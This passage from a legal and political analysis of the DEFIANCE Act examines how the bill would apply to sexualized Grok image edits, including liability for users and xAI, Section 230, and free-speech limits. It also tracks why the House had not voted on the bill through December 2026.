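Many of the Grok pictures fall outside the bill's definition of an intimate depiction. Under the part of the U.S. Code that the bill would keep, the image must show uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or a post-pubescent female nipple, or sexual fluids on or from the person's body, or sexually explicit conduct. An ordinary bikini covers all the listed body parts, as does most lingerie, which Durbin had mentioned in the same speech when describing what AI tools do to women. A woman could not sue under the bill over a bikini edit, however realistic or humiliating. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would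 not help her either, because it uses the same definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes.

This probably excludes a large share of the millions of images. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud found people in "minimal attire", a category much wider than nudity, in 53% of 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December. Some edits are more likely to meet the test. Conger and colleagues describe images of women drenched in fluids or holding sex toys. A picture that appears to show semen could qualify, as could one that shows a simulated sex act.

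If an edit qualifies, the user who requested it is the easiest defendant to hold liable. A court might find that he produced the image, or that he solicited and received it from Grok, and either would make him liable. Because Grok replied publicly, he would have trouble denying that he meant other people to see it.

The case against xAI is harder. The company must have "knowingly produced" or "knowingly disclosed" the forgery, and recklessness is enough only on the questions of consent and harm. Durbin blurred that distinction when he spoke of reckless misconduct. xAI could say that its software made millions of pictures and that no employee knew about any particular one. A victim could reply that the company built and ran the tool, and knew by early January what people were using it for. It is hard to predict which argument would win, though "knowingly" most naturally refers to the specific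 forgery, which favors xAI. The victim's position improves once she has complained. On January 5 one woman replied "Immediately delete this" to a sexualized image of herself. If the company receives such a message and leaves a qualifying image up, it can't easily claim that it still doesn't know about that image.

S. 1837 leaves Section 230 alone because the bill provides that it does not limit any other federal law. Section 230 does not protect a service from liability for content that the service itself created or developed. According to the Congressional Research Service, some courts hold that a service develops content when it contributes directly and materially to what makes the content unlawful. Section 230 should protect X when a user uploads a deepfake made elsewhere, because X only hosts it. But when a user asks Grok to turn a holiday photo into a nude, Grok generates the naked body,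 which looks like a material contribution to the illegality. xAI could still argue that Grok merely carried out the user's idea, but that defense is weaker than an ordinary host's and weaker than xAI's argument about knowledge.

Even a favorable ruling on all of these points would not help most victims of the January images, because the bill has no clause that applies it to past conduct, and American courts presume that new liability covers only conduct after a law takes effect. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, relied on existing law when she sued xAI in New York two days after the Senate passed the bill.

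### Free speech

A fake nude is usually protected speech unless it is legally obscene. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to survive strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass. The government must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. In a letter to Durbin and Graham, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) argued that the DEFIANCE Act would probably pass. It described the harm to victims as severe and sometimes irreversible, and added that the bill also protects speech because the fear of such images silences the people they depict. On whether the means were restrictive, it noted that a defendant must act knowingly and be at least reckless about consent. The Supreme Court had accepted recklessness as sufficient in a 2023 case about threats. The Center also cited the bill's limitations, which protect free expression and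 good-faith disclosures made to help the victim.

State courts offer some support. By the time of the Congressional Research Service's 2022 briefing, the highest courts of Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Texas and Vermont had rejected free-speech challenges to laws against sharing real intimate images, and four of the five had applied strict scrutiny. But those courts relied heavily on the privacy of what real images expose. A forgery invents that content, so a court would have to give more weight to distress and reputation.

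On the day of the vote, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, presented the bill as a way to govern AI "without overreach" (ITIF, 2026). According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, ITIF reasoned that lawful speech would be safe because liability would fall on whoever creates or shares a forgery, and not on the service hosting it. This argument depends on courts reading the bill as Durbin did in 2024. If they read it as he did in January 2026, platforms would have more reason to delete anything doubtful.

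The bill looks most vulnerable when applied to satire. If an article about a scandal included a realistic picture of a naked president, captioned as a joke, the caption would be no defense, and the president would not need to show that anyone was fooled. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let a famous minister collect damages for emotional distress over a crude sexual parody, partly because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact. That consideration is irrelevant under the DEFIANCE Act. The satirist would have to rely on the 2022 law's exception for matters of public concern, and would learn whether it applied only after being sued.

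The Cato Institute (2026) makes a similar complaint about the NO FAKES Act, a separate bill on digital replicas. It warns that people who dislike criticism will insist it serves no public interest. As an example, it cites Senator Peter Welch, who said that an AI-made ad attacking a Vermont congresswoman "was not satire". Welch also cosponsors the DEFIANCE Act, according to Senator Dick Durbin's office in *Durbin Successfully Passes Bill To Combat Nonconsensual, Sexually-Explicit Deepfake Images*.

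Supporters can answer that the images humiliate people even when no one is deceived, and that a satirist remains free to draw the president naked. This answer is convincing for private individuals but less so for politicians, and a court might well protect satire of politicians while upholding the rest of the law. The bill provides that its other parts would survive such a ruling.

Private creation raises a different doubt, because most of the harms in the Center for Democracy & Technology's letter come from people spreading the images, and a file that nobody else has seen causes none of those. The bill addresses this by requiring harm or likely harm, but its findings make that requirement hard to interpret. One finding describes victims as profoundly harmed when someone discloses a forgery, obtains one, or makes one with intent to disclose it, which leaves out a person who makes one and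 keeps it. Another states that victims can suffer whenever a forgery depicts them against their will. If judges adopted this broader view, nearly every private forgery would meet the requirement. The narrower view is easier to defend under the First Amendment.

### Finding the defendant, and getting paid

A victim who doesn't know who made the image can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for subpoenas. The platform then hands over what it has on the account, and the internet provider may be able to match an IP address to a customer. Aikey explains that this can fail if the address is overseas or belongs to a café's public Wi-Fi. By then the victim has paid for months of legal work and, without a defendant, cannot recover the legal fees the bill provides for.

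Foreign defendants are a problem even when the victim knows who they are. An American court may lack authority over someone who has never dealt with the United States, and if it does rule for the victim, the victim may need a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

The size of the award hardly matters when the defendant has no money. The New Jersey woman who won $8.7 million in 2025 had little hope of collecting it. Rosen notes that this is one reason some scholars prefer criminal law, which can punish people who cannot pay. An order to delete the files would still have some value against a poor defendant if he obeyed it.

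Aikey proposes two ways to make anonymous creators easier to find. Congress could require AI companies to embed hidden data in each image that links it to a user's account, or to verify the identity of anyone who uses a tool capable of making realistic sexual images. In both cases the company would reveal the name only under a subpoena or court order. Either measure would help against customers of a commercial service such as Grok, but would do little about someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer.

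## The stall in the House, January to December 2026

Victims will have none of these rights unless the House passes the bill, which it has had since January. Mike Johnson, the Louisiana Republican who as Speaker largely controls what the House votes on, has said he supports the bill, but by early December he had not brought it to a vote.

### Two texts and four routes to a vote

The House has two versions of the bill. Ocasio-Cortez's, H.R. 3562, has been in the House Judiciary Committee since she introduced it on May 21, 2025. Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, chairs the committee and decides which bills it takes up. The Senate's bill, S. 1837, is held at the desk, so Johnson could bring it to the floor without going through Jordan's committee.

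S. 1837 and H.R. 3562 are substantively the same, according to Fox News' *Bipartisan push to sue AI companies over deepfake images* (2026). If the House passed S. 1837 unchanged, it would go straight to the president, while H.R. 3562 would still have to go through the Senate, where a single objection could block quick passage.

| Route | What it needs | Who controls it | Tried by early December? |
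|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of the rules | Two-thirds of the members voting | The Speaker | No |
| Special rule | A majority for the rule, then a majority for the bill | The Speaker, through the Rules Committee | No |
| Discharge petition | Signatures from 218 members | Any member can start one | Unclear |
| Attachment to a larger bill | Passage of the larger bill by both chambers | Leaders and negotiators in both chambers | Yes, in 2025 and 2026 |

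Suspension of the rules is the obvious choice for a bill like the DEFIANCE Act. The House uses this procedure for measures that few members oppose. It limits debate to 40 minutes and allows no floor amendments. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act under suspension by a vote of 409 to 2.

A discharge petition is the one route House leaders don't control. It can force a bill out of committee once 218 members, a majority of the full House, have signed. When the House passed its annual defense bill in July, 211 Democrats voted, according to MS NOW's *Democrats turn annual defense bill into a vote on Trump's Iran war* (2026). If that many signed, the petition would need seven Republicans. H.R. 3562 has at least seven Republican backers: Laurel Lee, the five other original cosponsors, and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida.

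But cosponsoring a bill is much easier than defying the Speaker, and with this count nearly every Democrat would have to sign a discharge petition. It is unclear whether anyone has filed one. A petition that reached 218 signatures in December would also have to wait seven legislative days, and the House may not have that many left.

Durbin has twice tried to attach the DEFIANCE Act to the annual defense bill. He filed it as an amendment in September 2025 (Office of Sen. Dick Durbin, 2025). In June 2026 he tried again with Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who now chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. The committee's *Grassley, Durbin Advance Bipartisan Packages in National Defense Authorization Act* describes two packages of amendments. One paired the DEFIANCE Act with the STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims of child sexual abuse sue companies that host images of it. The other included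 the James T. Woods Act, a bill on the sexual extortion of children.

The Senate would still have to select the filed amendments for the floor and approve them, as Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) explained. On July 14 Josh Hawley announced that he had negotiated the STOP CSAM Act into a package of agreed changes to the Senate's defense bill, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley Negotiates Inclusion of STOP CSAM Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Major Child Safety, Law Enforcement Groups Call on Congress* also describes the James T. Woods Act as attached. It is unclear whether the DEFIANCE Act was included. Sponsors usually publicize such a success, so the lack of an announcement suggests that it wasn't, but doesn't prove it.

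The House passed its defense bill on July 22, by 216 to 212. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared it with a Senate committee's version. Even if the Senate adds the DEFIANCE Act, the two chambers must agree on a final text, which would give House Republican leaders another chance to remove it.

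### The campaign for a vote

On January 22, nine days after the Senate vote, Ocasio-Cortez and Lee held a press conference at the Capitol with Paris Hilton, the reality television star and activist. Hilton, who was 19 when a private video of her was released without her consent, said that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her now exist. Francesca Mani, a 17-year-old from New Jersey, described becoming a deepfake victim at 14. She said her school's administrators told her that nobody could be held accountable because no laws existed.

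Both sponsors sounded confident, but they described different next steps. *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026), from Ocasio-Cortez's office, reports that she asked Johnson to put the bill on the floor as quickly as possible and spoke of "positive and encouraging conversations" with him. Lee hoped the Judiciary Committee would consider the bill first, Mollenkamp reported in *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill*, so her plan depended on Jordan as well as Johnson.

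Garcia reported that day in *Paris Hilton joins forces with AOC to push for new law* that Johnson had already backed the bill. House Republican leaders did not respond to the Washington Examiner's request for comment.

Ocasio-Cortez blamed the first bill's failure on timing. In the Washington Examiner's *Paris Hilton teams up with AOC to push House* (2026), she said it had passed "very close to the end of the term" and expected a better reception this time because the Senate had acted earlier. But the Senate passed the first bill in July 2024, more than five months before that Congress ended. The House has now had the second bill for about twice that long.

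Earlier forecasts had also been wrong. In May 2025 Omny Miranda Martone, whose Sexual Violence Prevention Association helped write the bill, told Axios (2025) that it would probably pass the Senate very quickly and the House a few months later, but the Senate took almost eight months to pass it.

The bill's next public boost was OpenAI's endorsement in June 2026, which ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Backs US Defiance Act Against Nonconsensual Deepfakes* (2026) dates to June 24. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called the bill "smart legislation" and hoped that the House would pass it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act* presents this as the first endorsement by an AI company, which is true only if one doesn't count Microsoft, also on the announcement's list of endorsers.

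Graham, the bill's lead Republican in the Senate, died in July. Ocasio-Cortez called him and Hawley "instrumental" in winning bipartisan support. When asked about the House, she said, "we just gotta ask Jim Jordan".

When reporters asked on July 21, Johnson said he supported the bill but was unsure of its status in committee, according to Wheeler's *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don't Want To Pass It*. Jordan told Politico that no committee action was planned. He called the bill "very important" and added, "We're talking to Laurel about it", but gave no date.

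Politico published those remarks on July 23. In the same article, four people working closely on the bill said that Republican leaders were blocking it because they did not want to give Ocasio-Cortez a major victory. She had told Politico that week that she was "not ruling out" running for president in 2028. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) quotes one of the four saying that "everything is aligned for it to pass" except the leaders' willingness to let her have the victory. Lee expressed "growing concern" about the delay.

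A week later Ocasio-Cortez made the accusation herself, complaining on a political talk show that dislike of her was letting abusers "run amok" (DeFrank, 2026, *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*). In January she had told reporters that the effort wasn't "about individual credit" and had offered to attend a White House signing ceremony.

Hilton returned to the Capitol on November 17, ten months after an earlier appearance there, and told the House that current laws weren't protecting victims, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez appeared with her outside the building, as photographed in Williams's *An act of DEFIANCE* (2026). The digital rights group Fight for the Future has also been asking people to call House leaders before the December break. Its *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* claims that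 the only obstacle is whether Johnson will hold a vote. As of December 2, Semblen still listed the bill as held at the desk.

### Why the House has not voted

The claim made to Politico fits the public facts well. Johnson and Jordan both praise the bill, neither has publicly named a problem with it, and a vote under suspension would take less than an afternoon. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act about ten weeks after the Senate did, even though that law puts heavier duties on platforms than the DEFIANCE Act would. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had a Republican lead sponsor in the Senate and the first lady's support. Durbin's office had expected a civil bill to pass more easily than a criminal one, but only the criminal bill has become law.

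The claim fits the events better than the sources support it. All four people were working on the bill, so they presumably wanted it to pass and had a reason to embarrass whoever was holding it up. The two whom Raw Story quotes state a conclusion about the leaders' motives, but neither describes hearing it from a leader. Lee's comments may be better evidence, since she has little to gain from embarrassing her own party. She told Politico, "I do not think, on any level, that should be a barrier" to a vote. If she meant Ocasio-Cortez's ambitions, as the context suggests, she came close to conceding that they were a barrier.

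Fear of helping a presidential candidate explains the House's inaction in 2026 better than in 2024. The House let the first bill lapse long before July 2026, when a New Hampshire poll put Ocasio-Cortez narrowly ahead in the 2028 Democratic field, with 22%. She was already the lead House sponsor in 2024, and some Republicans may have disliked that too, but nobody has produced evidence that this stopped the bill then. If leaders were worried only about formal credit, they could pass S. 1837, which is Durbin's bill, though she would still get much of the attention.

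Johnson's uncertainty about the committee does not explain the delay, because the Senate's bill isn't in a committee.

Jordan's answer leaves more room for an innocent explanation. If he and Lee are discussing the text, he may have an objection that neither has made public. In January Lee told reporters that "extensive work" had dealt with any First Amendment issues and that the bill would not affect Section 230. Someone had probably raised those concerns. Durbin had made her job harder by telling the Senate that victims could sue X and Grok. Nine days later Lee described the bill as "not a cause of action against a tech company", but in July Fox News was still calling it a push to sue AI companies. A Republican could reasonably want the text to settle whether victims could sue tech companies, although any change would send the bill back to the Senate.

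Industry opposition seems less likely. Ocasio-Cortez said in January that tech companies were "OK on that front", and the endorsements from OpenAI, Microsoft and Mozilla support her claim. xAI has the clearest reason to object, given what Durbin said about Grok, but there is no public sign that it has lobbied against the bill.

By December 2, Semblen, which sorts members of Congress by their public statements, had found eight supporters of the act and no opponents across both chambers. It listed the other 525 members as not on record. The House bill alone has nearly 60 cosponsors, so Semblen's method misses most supporters and could miss opponents as well.

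A shortage of time explains a little of the delay. As of July 21, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year (Duball, 2026). Republican hard-liners had also been blocking the House floor until July 14, when Johnson won a procedural vote to reopen it (Bullis, 2026). But hard-liners block the floor by voting down special rules, which bills considered under suspension don't need. The House has also found time for bills its leaders want. On December 1, Republicans passed a sweeping jobs and development bill after winning the vote on its special rule 213 to 210.

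Leaders may also have preferred to settle several technology bills at once. In June the White House and Senator Marsha Blackburn were trying to combine children's online safety rules, the NO FAKES Act and limits on state AI laws into one deal, while a House committee had its own children's safety package. Axios found that the two chambers were far apart and that factions within the White House disagreed. Axios did not name the DEFIANCE Act among the bills in the White House deal, but competition from other technology bills could have delayed it too. This would explain why it got little attention, but not why Johnson left it out of routine suspension votes.

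Politics is the most likely main cause, perhaps in a milder form than the four people described. Leaders could have let the bill stall without deciding to kill it, because they saw no advantage in putting effort into a Democrat's best-known proposal and faced no obvious consequences for waiting.

### If this Congress ends without a vote

If the House does nothing by early January 2027, both bills lapse. Sponsors would have to introduce new bills and collect cosponsors again, and the Senate would have to pass its version a third time. Sponsors could reuse the current text, but finding people to push it may be harder. Graham has died, and Durbin, who announced in April 2025 that he would not run again, leaves the Senate when this Congress ends. Hawley and Mike Lee of Utah, both original cosponsors, are the obvious Republicans to take Graham's place.

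The next House should be friendlier to the bill, since Democrats appear set to control it after the November election. By the day of Hilton's return, Roll Call was running headlines about Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries's legislative priorities and about Democrats hiring staff for investigations. A blog post, Defenders of Democracy Academy's *Hakeem Jeffries Had His Chance* (2026), discusses him as a prospective Speaker. As Speaker, Jeffries would have no reason to deny Ocasio-Cortez a win, and he could bring up a new bill without waiting for Jordan.

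The difficulty could then move to the Senate. Both earlier versions passed there in minutes because no senator objected, and Ocasio-Cortez was not running for president when either passed. If she is running by the time a third version arrives, any one Republican could refuse consent. The sponsors would then need days of floor time and probably 60 votes to end debate.
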